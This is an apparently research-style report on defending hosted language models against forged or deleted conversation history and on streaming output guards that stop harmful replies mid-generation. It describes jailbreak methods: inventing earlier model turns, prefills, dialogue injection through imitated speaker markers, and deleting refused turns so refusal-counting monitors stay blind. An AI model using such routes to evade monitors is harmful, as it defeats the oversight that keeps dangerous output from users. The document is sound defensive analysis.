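The test would have to be larger than most so far. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 20% and 25%, it would need about 1,100 tasks in each condition. With the 159 tasks in *MT-JailBench*, it could reliably detect only differences of about 13 points or more. Using the same tasks in every condition should reduce these numbers somewhat. The test would also need several models from different companies, since conversation history raised the success rate of attacks involving illegal activities by more than 30 points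 on GPT-4o Mini but slightly lowered it on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

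## Can a stateless API trust the history it is sent?

A program that calls a model through an API (the interface that lets other software use the model) often supplies the conversation history itself. Whoever controls the program can therefore rewrite that history before the model or any monitor receives it, and a monitor can check only the version it is sent.

### Why callers keep the record

If a provider stores no conversations, any of its machines can answer any request, because the request contains everything the model needs. Most providers chose the design for this reason, according to Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think*, a disclosure from March 2025. They also save on storage costs and can't leak conversations they never stored. However, developers have to resend a growing transcript with every request, which can mean megabytes each time for a complex agent,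 according to VentureBeat.

Developers also have good reasons to edit the history. An agent that has run hundreds of searches may no longer need the early results, and Anthropic offers a feature that replaces them with a placeholder. Other programs summarise old turns when a conversation gets too long, or remove a password that somebody pasted by mistake. A developer might start a conversation with one company's model and continue it with another's, so some of the turns labelled as the second model's were written by the first.

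### Forged turns

Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Peru, and the model answers Lima. The user then asks how many people live there, but the caller changes the recorded answer to Cusco before sending the new question. The model might correct the mistake or give the population of Cusco, but nothing in the request shows that the caller wrote the wrong answer. Anthropic tells developers that earlier assistant messages needn't come from Claude, and its sample code includes an assistant greeting that the programmer wrote.

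A caller who supplies both the new prompt $q_t$ and the history $H_{t-1}$ controls the whole input. The history is then just the first part of one long prompt, so a forged conversation of fifty turns is a single-turn attack. The monitors that did well at reading whole transcripts, such as TurnGate, did so on unaltered ones.

Microsoft tested an attack in which the caller invented an earlier turn in the history it sent, where the model already seemed willing to help with a forbidden subject, and then asked the model to go on. It tried this on 20 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, with up to five attempts at each task, and checked the outputs by hand. It reports that the method works against most leading AI systems. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot were not exposed, because they keep the conversation on their own servers.

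The test shows that forging a turn is an easy way to jailbreak a model, but not how much the forgery helps. Microsoft gives no results for the same requests without the forged turn, and some of the tasks were mild, such as a rant full of swearing or a story with a knife fight. A few models would probably have done those anyway within five tries. The models also date from early 2025 or before.

Only someone who controls the program that calls the model can forge a turn in this way. A customer who types into a bank's chatbot can't do it, because the bank's server keeps the transcript. The bank's developers can, and so can anyone who opens an API account.

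### Deleted turns

Callers can also leave turns out. If Anthropic's classifiers stop a reply, the developer has to reset the conversation before continuing. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* allows removing the refused turn, rephrasing it or clearing the whole history, and its sample code clears everything. Without a reset, the refusals continue, presumably because the classifier still receives the refused request as part of the earlier turns.

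Anthropic's instruction to drop a refused question from the conversation history makes sense for honest users. A student whose question about a toxin sets off a false alarm can remove it and carry on with the rest of the homework. But a monitor that reads only the next request can't detect that there was a refusal. If it blocked anyone with three refusals in a conversation, it would never block an attacker who followed Anthropic's instructions, because its count would stay at zero.

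Anthropic's 30-day logs for the Fable and Mythos models still contain the refusal, so a monitor that works across an account could count it. Anthropic also charges for refused prompts in some categories, including biology, even when the model wrote nothing. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get past its safeguards. However, the charge is small. At Claude Opus 5.5's price of $4 per million input tokens, a refused prompt of 1,000 tokens costs 0.4 cents. An attacker who sent 660,000 of them, the number of queries Davies and colleagues used in their automated search, would pay about $2,600.

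Anthropic also keeps a trace of the conversation when developers ask it to retry refused requests on another model. It stores a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the conversation so far, with the name of the model that took over. For about an hour, later requests in that conversation go straight to the second model. The purpose is to avoid paying for attempts that would probably fail again. The hash would make a poor defence, because rewording the refused turn changes it.

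### Keeping the history on the server

The obvious remedy is for the provider to store the conversation itself, and the three largest American providers now offer this. Google's *Interactions API*, which became generally available in June 2026, stores the history by default, though developers can switch this off. Google's older interface still works. OpenAI has a conversation object that lasts beyond the 30-day limit on single responses. Anthropic's test version deletes a conversation within an hour of its last use.

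Storing a conversation doesn't necessarily make it trustworthy, though. According to OpenAI's *Create a conversation*, a developer can start a conversation with up to 20 items of their choosing, including messages in the model's name, which are "presumed to have been generated by the model". Developers can also add items later, as OpenAI's *Create items* describes, and delete them with a command listed in OpenAI's *Items*. Microsoft's point about ChatGPT, whose users can't change what the model wrote, therefore doesn't apply to every service that stores conversations. Developers can write the model's messages in a stored OpenAI conversation much as they can with a stateless API.

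A provider could fix this and still let developers edit the model's input freely. It would mark which turns its own model wrote, and keep deleted turns where the safety monitor could read them but the model could not. The drawback is that the provider would be storing text that a developer had deleted, possibly because it contained a password or a patient's name.

Nor does storage stop an attacker from opening a new conversation with a clean record.

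### Signing the history

Microsoft also suggests cryptographic signatures, which would let a provider check a history without storing it. After each reply, the service would compute a tag

$$\sigma_t = \mathrm{MAC}_k(H_{t-1}, q_t, r_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the reply and $k$ is a key that only the provider has. MAC stands for message authentication code, a short string that nobody can feasibly produce without the key. The caller sends the tag back with the transcript, and the service computes it again. If anybody has changed a word, the two won't match.

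The tag has to cover the whole conversation, including the newest reply. If it covered only the reply, a caller could take a genuine "Yes, of course" from a chat about recipes and put it after a very different question.

Signing does not detect turns deleted from the end of a conversation. Suppose the model answers two questions and refuses the third. The caller can send back the first two turns with their valid tag and ask a different third question. That history is genuine, so the check passes. To detect the earlier third turn, the provider would have to store something, even if only a conversation identifier and a turn count.

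#### Anthropic's check on reasoning

Anthropic already runs a check much like this for a different purpose. Its models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and the API returns this reasoning to the caller as an encrypted "thinking block". The caller sends the block back with the next request so the model can build on it. Some people found that they could get Claude to print the hidden reasoning by editing the part of the conversation that came before a thinking block, and they then used that reasoning to train rival models.

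To stop this, the API now checks that everything before a thinking block, including the instructions, the tools and all earlier messages, is unchanged since the model wrote that block. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a request that fails this check gets an error unless the developer has chosen to have the affected reasoning removed, in which case the model answers without it. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* announced on 9 November 2026 that the check covers every account using Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. For several slightly older models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, it covers only accounts opened since the end of August.

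The check protects the reasoning but not the visible turns, so it doesn't stop forged conversations. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, callers may leave out the reasoning from earlier turns except during tool use, so the check has nothing to examine in a forged history without thinking blocks. Anthropic couldn't easily close this gap by requiring a thinking block with every model turn, because Claude sometimes skips the reasoning on a simple question and Anthropic explicitly allows turns from another company's model.

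Still, the check shows that a provider can cryptographically link the turns of a long conversation in a widely used product. It also interferes with common edits that developers make, so Anthropic had to offer replacements, such as ways to summarise old turns and to change tools partway through.

OpenAI also returns reasoning in encrypted form to developers who manage the history themselves. Google's newer interface attaches an encrypted signature to the reasoning, according to Philipp Schmid's post announcing Google's guide to it. Both companies describe this as a way to preserve the model's reasoning between turns, a more limited aim than proving that the visible conversation is genuine.

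### Refusing turns that the caller wrote

A provider could reject any model turn that its own model didn't write. This would stop the attack Microsoft tested, but also break programs that use invented turns to show the model a format, or that bring in a conversation from elsewhere.

Anthropic has banned one kind of caller-written text, the prefill. A prefill is the beginning of the model's reply, and the model continues from there. A caller can harmlessly supply "The answer is (" for a multiple-choice question, so that Claude writes a letter next. An attacker could supply the first words of an agreement to help. Zou and colleagues' program searches for gibberish that makes a model begin its reply this way, but a prefill makes the search unnecessary. Claude models up to version 4.5 accept prefills, and later ones return an error.

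However, the ban covers only the last message, so callers can still write any of the model's earlier turns. *Dialogue Injection Attack* (2025) describes inventing an earlier turn in which the model seems to have begun complying, to get the effect of a prefill. Banning prefills therefore removes the most direct method but leaves a fairly close substitute.

Anthropic makes an exception for a pre-written beginning to a reply if its own model wrote it before a classifier interrupted. In some cases the developer can send the unfinished reply to a second model, which continues where the first stopped. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* requires the added message to repeat the interrupted reply and the developer to include a token from the refusal. A similar rule for earlier turns would amount to signed history.

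### Transcripts inside an ordinary message

Even with perfect signatures, an attacker could easily put an invented conversation inside a normal user message. The provider could confirm that the user sent the message, but not that the conversation quoted in it took place.

*Dialogue Injection Attack* shows how to do this through an ordinary web chat, without API access. The attacker imitates the markers that separate one speaker's text from another's, so that part of a user's message looks to the model like one of its own replies. (The idea comes from SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form.) A provider can strip those markers out of user messages, but it can't sensibly ban quoted conversations, because people often paste in interviews, support chats and scenes from plays.

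How much signing could achieve therefore depends on how much better a forged turn works than a quoted one. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2024) comes closest to measuring this. It compared forged histories with a role-play prompt that openly asked the model to continue a conversation the user had supplied. Forged histories did better by 7% to 16% on most models, but on InternLM-7B they succeeded 73% of the time, against 82% for the role-play prompt. The models are old and the study used crude keyword scoring. But if the gap is still about that size, an attacker who could no longer forge turns would lose little by pasting them into a prompt instead. Bullwinkel and colleagues' result with pasted conversations also suggests this.

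### Making forged history matter less

The remaining two remedies accept that the history may be false. One is to train the model to doubt it. *Goal Hijacking Attack on Large Language Models via Pseudo-Conversation Injection* (2024) points out that models cannot check who wrote a turn. A forged reply can also match exactly what the model would have written. A model could perhaps learn to notice replies that are out of character, such as an offer to help with a nerve agent, but it would then also become suspicious of genuine histories that another model had written.

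It may be better to train the model to refuse to continue with a harmful request even when the history shows that it agreed, whether it really did or the caller forged the agreement. This would also help against real multi-turn attacks, and the model wouldn't need to detect forged turns. There seems to be no published test of how well such training works against forged histories.

The other remedy is to judge the new reply, whatever the history contains. Attackers learn nothing from a turn they invented themselves. They gain only what the model adds to it, and an exchange classifier can check that addition. Microsoft also recommends input and output filters as a further layer for models that accept forged turns.

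The classifier has to read some of the history to understand a reply like "yes, but twice as much", and a forged history could mislead it too. An attacker might invent twenty turns about running a licensed laboratory. The provider could have the classifier judge the reply twice, once with the history and once with only the latest prompt, and block it if either check finds harm. This resembles the pretext stripping that Kumarappan and Mujoo suggest for requests. Judging twice would require more computing and cause more false alarms. If each check wrongly blocked 0.05% of harmless replies, together they would block between 0.05% and 0.1%, depending on how often they made the same mistakes.

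Deleted turns are harder for this approach to handle than invented ones, because a monitor like TurnGate has to track what information the user already has. If a caller deletes real turns, the monitor underestimates this and may let the final piece through. Invented turns are mainly a danger to the model. They make the monitor overestimate what the user has and block too early, which inconveniences only the caller who invented them.

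### Models on the attacker's own computer

None of these remedies works against someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer. That person writes the entire input, including the markers for each speaker, and can prefill the reply or switch off any filter. Microsoft notes that signatures could work there only if developers changed the model's input architecture to support them. Even then, the user could retrain the model to ignore signatures, or remove its refusal training and have no need to forge a conversation. A company that hosts an open-weight model for others can still store or sign conversations, because it controls the server.

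### Measuring what trusted history is worth

To find out how much trusted history helps, a tester would have to let the attacker switch methods. Let $f$ be the success rate with forged turns, $p$ the rate with the same conversation pasted into one message, and $c$ the rate with a real conversation. Blocking forged turns then lowers the attacker's best success rate by

$$\max(f, p, c) - \max(p, c).$$

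If forged turns succeeded 30% of the time, pasted ones 24% and real conversations 20% (all invented figures), forging would add 6 percentage points over pasting. A tester who compared forged turns only with the bare request, which might succeed 2% of the time, would put the benefit at 28 points. The comparison would need the same tasks, judge and number of attempts for each method.

Measuring the effect of deleted turns requires a separate test, which would run the same monitor on complete records of attacks and on the versions a caller would send after removing every refused turn. With the false-alarm rate held constant, the difference in the number of attacks caught measures how much a complete record helps. That difference could be large for a monitor that counts refusals and close to zero for one that judges only the latest reply.

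Providers would also want to know how many legitimate programs a strict rule would break. Anthropic can estimate this by counting how many ordinary customers' requests fail its check for edited conversations.

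## Can a harmful answer be stopped while it is streaming?

Chatbots usually show a reply while the model is still writing it, so the user doesn't have to wait for all of it. An output filter therefore has to judge the reply before it is complete, and it can't take back text that has already reached the user. An app can remove a message from the screen, but by then the user may have read or copied it, and a program that receives the reply through an API may have saved it.

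### How much text gets out

In this invented example, a model writes an 800-token reply at 50 tokens a second, in sentences of 20 tokens. The harm begins at token 201, the start of the eleventh sentence. The table compares several ways of checking the reply, assuming that the guard (the filter that watches the stream) is always right and works instantly.

| What the guard checks | When the user gets the text | Wait before the first text | Harmful tokens that get out |
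|---|---|---|---|
| Each token, stopping after two flags in a row | At once | None | 2 |
| Each sentence | At once | None | 20 |
| Each sentence | After the check | 0.4 seconds | 0 |
| The full reply | At once | None | 600 |
| The full reply | After the check | 16 seconds | 0 |

The token check needs two flags in a row so that one false flag doesn't end a harmless reply. It can't stop the model before token 202, so at least two harmful tokens reach the user. Holding back each sentence until the guard has checked it delays the text by 0.4 seconds, the time the model takes to write a 20-token sentence at 50 tokens per second. Waiting for the full 800-token reply takes 16 seconds, which defeats the purpose of streaming.

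How often the guard checks and how long the provider holds text back are separate choices. A provider that checks every token could hold back only the last two, which would delay the text by 0.04 seconds and let no harmful tokens out. With 20 tokens held back, even a guard that needed 15 harmful tokens to reach its threshold would stop the reply in time. Without a buffer, the guard's running time matters too, because every tenth of a second lets out five more tokens. The fault in Anthropic's 2025 prototype released up to 128 tokens after a flag, or about 2.6 seconds of text at this speed.

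Whether a small leak matters depends on the kind of harm. Twenty tokens of a long synthesis procedure are nearly useless, but somebody's home address fits in that space. Leaks can also add up. If an attacker can get the model to begin at a different step each time, ten stopped replies might together contain 200 harmful tokens, and an evaluation would still count all ten as successful stops.

Frequent checks also give a guard more chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless tokens at random and ended the reply at the first flag, it would stop almost every harmless reply of 800 tokens ($1 - 0.99^{800} \approx 99.97\%$). Requiring two flags in a row would cut that to about 8%, though the rule helps less in practice because real errors come in clusters.

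### Training a guard on unfinished replies

Ordinary filters learn from complete replies and do badly on unfinished ones. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) measured this with a filter built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The filter wrongly flagged about 7% of harmless replies when it read them whole, but 37% at some point when it judged them again after every new token, even though the researchers had tuned the number of flags required.

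A guard for streaming has to learn from unfinished replies, and its developer has to decide how to label them. Most training data has one label for each whole exchange. If a harmful reply opens with 200 harmless tokens, labelling those tokens as harmful trains the guard to flag ordinary introductions that could also lead to a safe answer.

Cunningham and colleagues solve this for Anthropic's linear probes without labelling individual tokens. The probe gives each token a score, and a positive score means that the exchange looks harmful. Suppose two replies share an opening, and one of them later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probability of harm during the opening towards 50%, because half of the examples with that opening have the harmful label. The researchers instead weight the error at each token by

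$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)},$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the probe's smoothed score at token $t$, and $\tau$, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores. If a harmful reply has scores of −4, −4 and 3 at three points, the weights are 0.1%, 0.1% and 99.8%. Training therefore hardly penalises the probe for scoring the opening as harmless, as long as the score rises once the harm appears. In a harmless reply, the same weights make a single high score very costly, which suits streaming because one flag is enough to end the reply.

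Another approach is to find the token where the harm begins. The Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how they did this for Qwen3Guard-Stream, a guard built on Alibaba's Qwen models. They cut each harmful reply off after every token and had several models continue it. They took the harm to begin at the first token where at least 85% of the continued replies were unsafe or debatable and a large model, given only the text so far, classified it as already unsafe. The large model's check matters because some models will continue almost any opening in a harmful way. The team then labelled every token from that point on as harmful.

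Qwen3Guard-Stream is a language model with two added classifiers, or heads. One classifies the user's full prompt, and the other classifies the reply after each new token. Both label text as safe, controversial or unsafe, and a provider can decide whether to block controversial text.

A guard can also try to predict where a reply is heading. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, trained one called StreamGuard to estimate

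$$\hat v_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} J\big(x,\, y_{\le t},\, \tilde y^{(m)}\big),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_{\le t}$ is the reply so far, each $\tilde y^{(m)}$ is a possible continuation and $J$ is a judge's harm score for the completed reply. They sampled 16 continuations at each point, four from each of four models. A reply that has got as far as "To build a bomb, first you must" contains nothing harmful yet, so a guard that looks for the first harmful token may let it continue. StreamGuard should give it a high score, because most continuations would be harmful.

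The continuations come from other models. If those models are less careful than the protected model, the guard could stop a reply that was about to become a refusal. When Kavumba and colleagues trained the guard on the worst of the 16 continuation scores instead of their average, it stopped more harmful replies in time (95.1% against 92.6%), but its false-positive rate on difficult harmless replies rose from 4.5% to 6.8%.

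Li and colleagues label tokens more crudely. A language model marks the harmful sentences in each reply, and they label every noun, verb and adjective in those sentences as harmful. They also train the guard to follow the rule that a harmful reply contains at least one harmful token and a harmless reply contains none. Many of the labelled words are harmless by themselves, so the guard has to learn from context which uses are harmful.

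### Deciding when to stop

A score for each token still has to become a decision to stop. In training, Cunningham and colleagues average the raw scores $z$ over the last 16 tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}.$$

Averaging the scores makes one odd word much less likely to end a harmless reply, but it slightly delays detection. If the raw score jumps from −4 to 4 at the first harmful token, the average reaches zero only after eight harmful tokens, or 0.16 seconds in the example. In production, the probe uses a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number between tokens. In tests on recorded attacks, the probe missed the fewest attacks when training used both the averaging and the weighted errors, and the most when it used neither.

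Qwen3Guard-Stream and StreamGuard use the two-flag rule from the example. Li and colleagues stop the reply once $k$ tokens have been flagged, wherever those tokens are. When they raised $k$ from 1 to 10, the share of stopped replies that were harmful rose from about 84% to 98%, but the share of harmful replies that the guard caught fell from about 99% to 91%. They suggest a low $k$ for children's products and a higher one for customer service.

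However, a total count is more likely to stop a harmless reply by mistake the longer the reply is. If 1% of tokens are falsely flagged, a harmless reply would average eight false flags over 800 tokens and sixteen over 1,600. Rules based on consecutive flags or a moving average don't accumulate flags over the whole reply, but a longer reply still gives them more chances to wrongly stop it.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SentGuard* that a single token carries too little meaning for a stable decision, so their guard checks the text after each sentence. In the example, it would run 40 times instead of 800. They trained it on replies cut off at sentence ends, with extra examples from around the point where the harm appears. On one public test, the guard caught 89% of harmful replies within two sentences, up from 61% without this training. Code, tables and text without punctuation may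 have no clear sentence ends, so a provider would also need to set a maximum length of text between checks.

### Accuracy and timing

| Guard | Harmful replies caught | Harmless replies flagged | How early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream (8 billion parameters) | 92.1% | 4.6% | 89.9% by the end of the first harmful sentence |
| StreamGuard (8 billion) | 95.1% | 4.5% | 92.6% by the end of the first harmful sentence |
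| Li and colleagues' monitor (7 billion) | 97.2% | 2.3% | After 18% of the reply on average |
| SentGuard (4 billion) | 97.4% within six sentences | 7.4% | 90.5% within two sentences |

Only Qwen3Guard-Stream and StreamGuard were tested on the same data here, and StreamGuard missed fewer harmful replies with about the same false-positive rate. The harmless replies in those tests deliberately resembled harmful ones, so both guards should raise fewer false alarms in ordinary use. Judging unfinished text is slightly less accurate than judging complete replies. Qwen3Guard-Stream's F1 score is about two points lower than that of the version that reads the whole reply.

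The timing figures provide little evidence about how quickly a guard would stop a reply like the one in the example, where the harm starts a quarter of the way through. According to Kavumba and colleagues, 91% of the harmful replies used to test Qwen3Guard-Stream and StreamGuard are harmful from the first sentence, so a guard that reacted mainly to the prompt would do well on that test. SentGuard's 90.5% has a similar weakness, because Yu and colleagues count sentences from the start of the reply instead of the start of the harm.

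Counting flags raised "by the end of the first harmful sentence" includes flags that came too early. The Qwen team used a stricter measure, which counted only first flags that fell inside the sentence human annotators had marked, and reported a rate of about 86%. If the flag comes at the end of that sentence, the user has already seen the sentence unless the provider held it back.

Cunningham and colleagues' best probe missed about 1.4% of recorded attacks, but they counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point, even after most of the answer. They warn that this may underestimate the attack success rate. The 1.4% is therefore the share of attacks the probe never flagged, and it doesn't measure how much text an attacker would have received.

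Some of the high scores don't carry over to other data. Alibaba's *PGuard* (2026) introduces a guard of the same name and also tests several rivals, including Li and colleagues' monitor. That monitor had an F1 score of 0.97 on Li and colleagues' own dataset but averaged 0.78 over eight datasets in *PGuard*, and it flagged 9% of the replies in a collection of real chats that were counted as harmless. SentGuard's advantage seems to hold up better. On the four public tests that Yu and colleagues used besides their own, it caught an average of 90.7% of harmful replies within two sentences, compared with 77.8% for Qwen3Guard-Stream, and both flagged about 8% of harmless replies.

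### Delay and running costs

Yu and colleagues keep the delay low by letting the model write the next sentence while the guard checks the previous one. The user sees each sentence only after it has passed. They estimated the delay for an average reply of 16 short pieces, with 36 milliseconds for each check. If the model paused for every check, the reply would finish 576 milliseconds late (16 × 36). With overlapping checks, it would finish 36 milliseconds late at speeds of up to 160 tokens a second, because only the final check adds time. At 320 tokens a second, the model writes faster than the guard can check, and the delay rises to about 100 milliseconds.

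These figures measure when the reply ends. The user still has to wait for the first piece, so in the example the first text would appear after about 0.44 seconds.

Guards that check every token can also keep up with the model. Those that Kavumba and colleagues timed took 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision, while the model in the example takes 20 milliseconds to write a token. Repeatedly running a filter meant for complete replies would be much less efficient. If it reread the 800-token reply from the start after every 32 tokens, it would read 10,400 tokens in total.

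A separate guard model still needs its own memory and processing time. *PGuard* avoids most of this by using the main model's activations, as Anthropic's probes do. The guard runs inside the serving engine, the software that runs a model for many users at once. For each token, it combines activations from several of the model's layers, with weights that depend on the token, and turns the result into risk scores. It can also score only every tenth token, which delays a flag by up to nine tokens.

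Even a tiny classifier can slow a serving engine if the engine has to wait for its score, because the wait delays every reply in the batch. The Alibaba team therefore transfers the scores while the engine is doing other work. On a model with 122 billion parameters, their classifier reduced throughput by 0.82% to 2.26%, whereas running a second large model as a guard can raise the total cost to as much as 2.7 times the original.

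Of the harmful replies PGuard caught, it flagged 86.3% within the first tenth of the text, but this excludes the ones it missed. Its false alarms are a bigger concern. It flagged between 4.4% and 5.4% of the replies in the collection of real chats, compared with 1.9% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. It may therefore work best as a first stage that uses little compute, with a slower model reviewing its flags. On a set of simple, harmless instructions, PGuard flagged 0.215% of replies, and a slower model's review reduced this to 0.056%.

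Holding text back also lets the provider replace a harmful passage instead of ending the reply. The Qwen team tested CARE, a method that holds back 40 tokens, deletes them if the guard flags them, and has the model try again, up to five times. On a set of mostly harmful prompts, the share of safe replies from a small Qwen model rose from 47.5% to 85.7%. The retries made users wait for about 70 extra tokens on average, or 1.4 seconds at 50 tokens a second. Ordinary users would probably wait less, since few of their replies would need a retry.

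If a model reasons before it answers and the provider hides the reasoning, the guard can start checking for harm before the user sees anything. With 500 tokens of hidden reasoning, the guard in the example would have ten seconds to do this. However, reasoning is harder to judge than a finished answer. In 569 examples that included reasoning, Qwen3Guard-Stream detected the harm within 128 tokens only about two thirds of the time.

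### What developers receive

When a classifier stops a streamed reply, the Claude API returns a successful response (HTTP status 200) rather than an error, with "refusal" as the reason for stopping. Part of the reply may already have reached the developer. The last part of the stream also gives the category of harm, such as cybersecurity, and a short explanation. Batch jobs list these refusals as successes too. Anthropic warns that developers who monitor only error rates will miss them.

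Other refusals look different. If Claude itself declines, the reply is ordinary text, and a request that fails Anthropic's input or copyright checks returns an error. An app that streams replies therefore has to look for the refusal marker, decide what to do with any text already on the screen, and clear the refused turn before continuing. Partial text doesn't prove that anything harmful got out, because the classifier may have checked and passed all of it.

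Amazon and Microsoft let developers choose whether to hold text back until a filter has scanned it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes for Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models from several companies. In the default, synchronous mode, the filter scans one or more pieces of the reply before the user gets them. In the asynchronous mode, Bedrock sends each piece before the scan has finished and blocks later pieces if it finds a problem, so some harmful text can reach the user. AWS's *GuardrailStreamConfiguration* lists the same two modes for another Bedrock streaming interface.

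Bedrock's agents also have a setting for how often the filter runs. According to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations*, the default is every 50 characters, and a longer interval means larger pieces and fewer checks. Fifty characters of English are roughly 12 tokens, so a model writing 50 tokens a second would take about a quarter of a second to write each piece.

Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes a similar choice for OpenAI's models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The default mode releases only text that has passed the filters, and Microsoft recommends it for uses such as customer chatbots in regulated industries. The alternative, Asynchronous Filter, sends text as soon as the model writes it. Microsoft recommends this for apps that need very fast replies and can remove text after showing it. The default mode can cause noticeable pauses. In *GPT4o Hangs after first chunk*, a 2024 thread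 on OpenAI's developer forum, users suggested that Azure's filter had made a reply stall after its first piece.

Removing text that has already arrived works only if the receiving software deletes it. An attacker with their own access to the API can keep it. The asynchronous modes are therefore reasonable for sparing ordinary users most of an offensive reply, but a poor choice for keeping weapon recipes from somebody who wants them.

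### Whether conversation history would help

A streaming guard may need to keep track of the current reply, but it can do this without storing earlier requests. PGuard has three versions. One scores each token separately, and the other two carry a summary of the text so far from one token to the next. On one model, carrying a summary raised the F1 score for replies from 0.795 to as much as 0.860. It also made the flags steadier. With the better of the two summary methods, about 93% of flagged texts kept a high risk score for at least 50 tokens in a row, compared with 60% to 69% without a summary. *PGuard* describes only the version without a summary as stateless, but the other two keep the summary only for the current request, so none of the three uses information from earlier requests.

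Earlier turns could still help if the request includes them, because they change how likely harm is before the reply begins. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is harmful, but the conversation so far raises the chance to one in ten. The guard's starting log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) would then be −2.2 instead of −6.9. If each harmful token added 0.5 and the guard stopped the reply when the total reached zero, it would need 5 harmful tokens with the history and 14 without it. At 50 tokens a second, the guard would stop the reply 0.18 seconds sooner, and a provider that held back each sentence would have kept those extra tokens from the user anyway.

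Conversation history should matter more in gradual attacks, where the final reply may look harmless without the earlier turns. A guard without the history might never reach its threshold if the reply's tokens provide almost no evidence. But Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiment on Llama suggests that earlier turns can also hide the harm from guards that read activations, such as Anthropic's probes and PGuard.

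No published test seems to isolate this effect in a streaming guard. A tester could take the final replies from successful multi-turn attacks and stream each one, unchanged, past the same guard in three settings. The guard would receive only the latest prompt in the first setting, the whole conversation in the second, and the latest prompt after an unrelated harmless conversation of the same length in the third. The third setting would show whether a longer input changes the result regardless of its content. For a guard that reads activations, the tester would have to run the same reply through the main model in each setting.

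People who had read the whole conversation would mark where the harm begins in each reply. Many of the replies should turn harmful late. The tester would adjust the guard's threshold in each setting until it flagged the same share of harmless replies, including replies from innocent conversations on the same subjects. Otherwise a guard that stopped every reply after a suspicious opening would look very fast. The main result would be the number of harmful tokens released before the guard stops the reply. If the guard missed a harmful reply, all of that reply's harmful tokens would count.

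Conversation history might be more useful for deciding how long to hold text back. A provider could stream normally to most users and release text one sentence at a time in conversations that have already been flagged. A user flagged by mistake would then face a 0.4-second delay instead of losing the answer.
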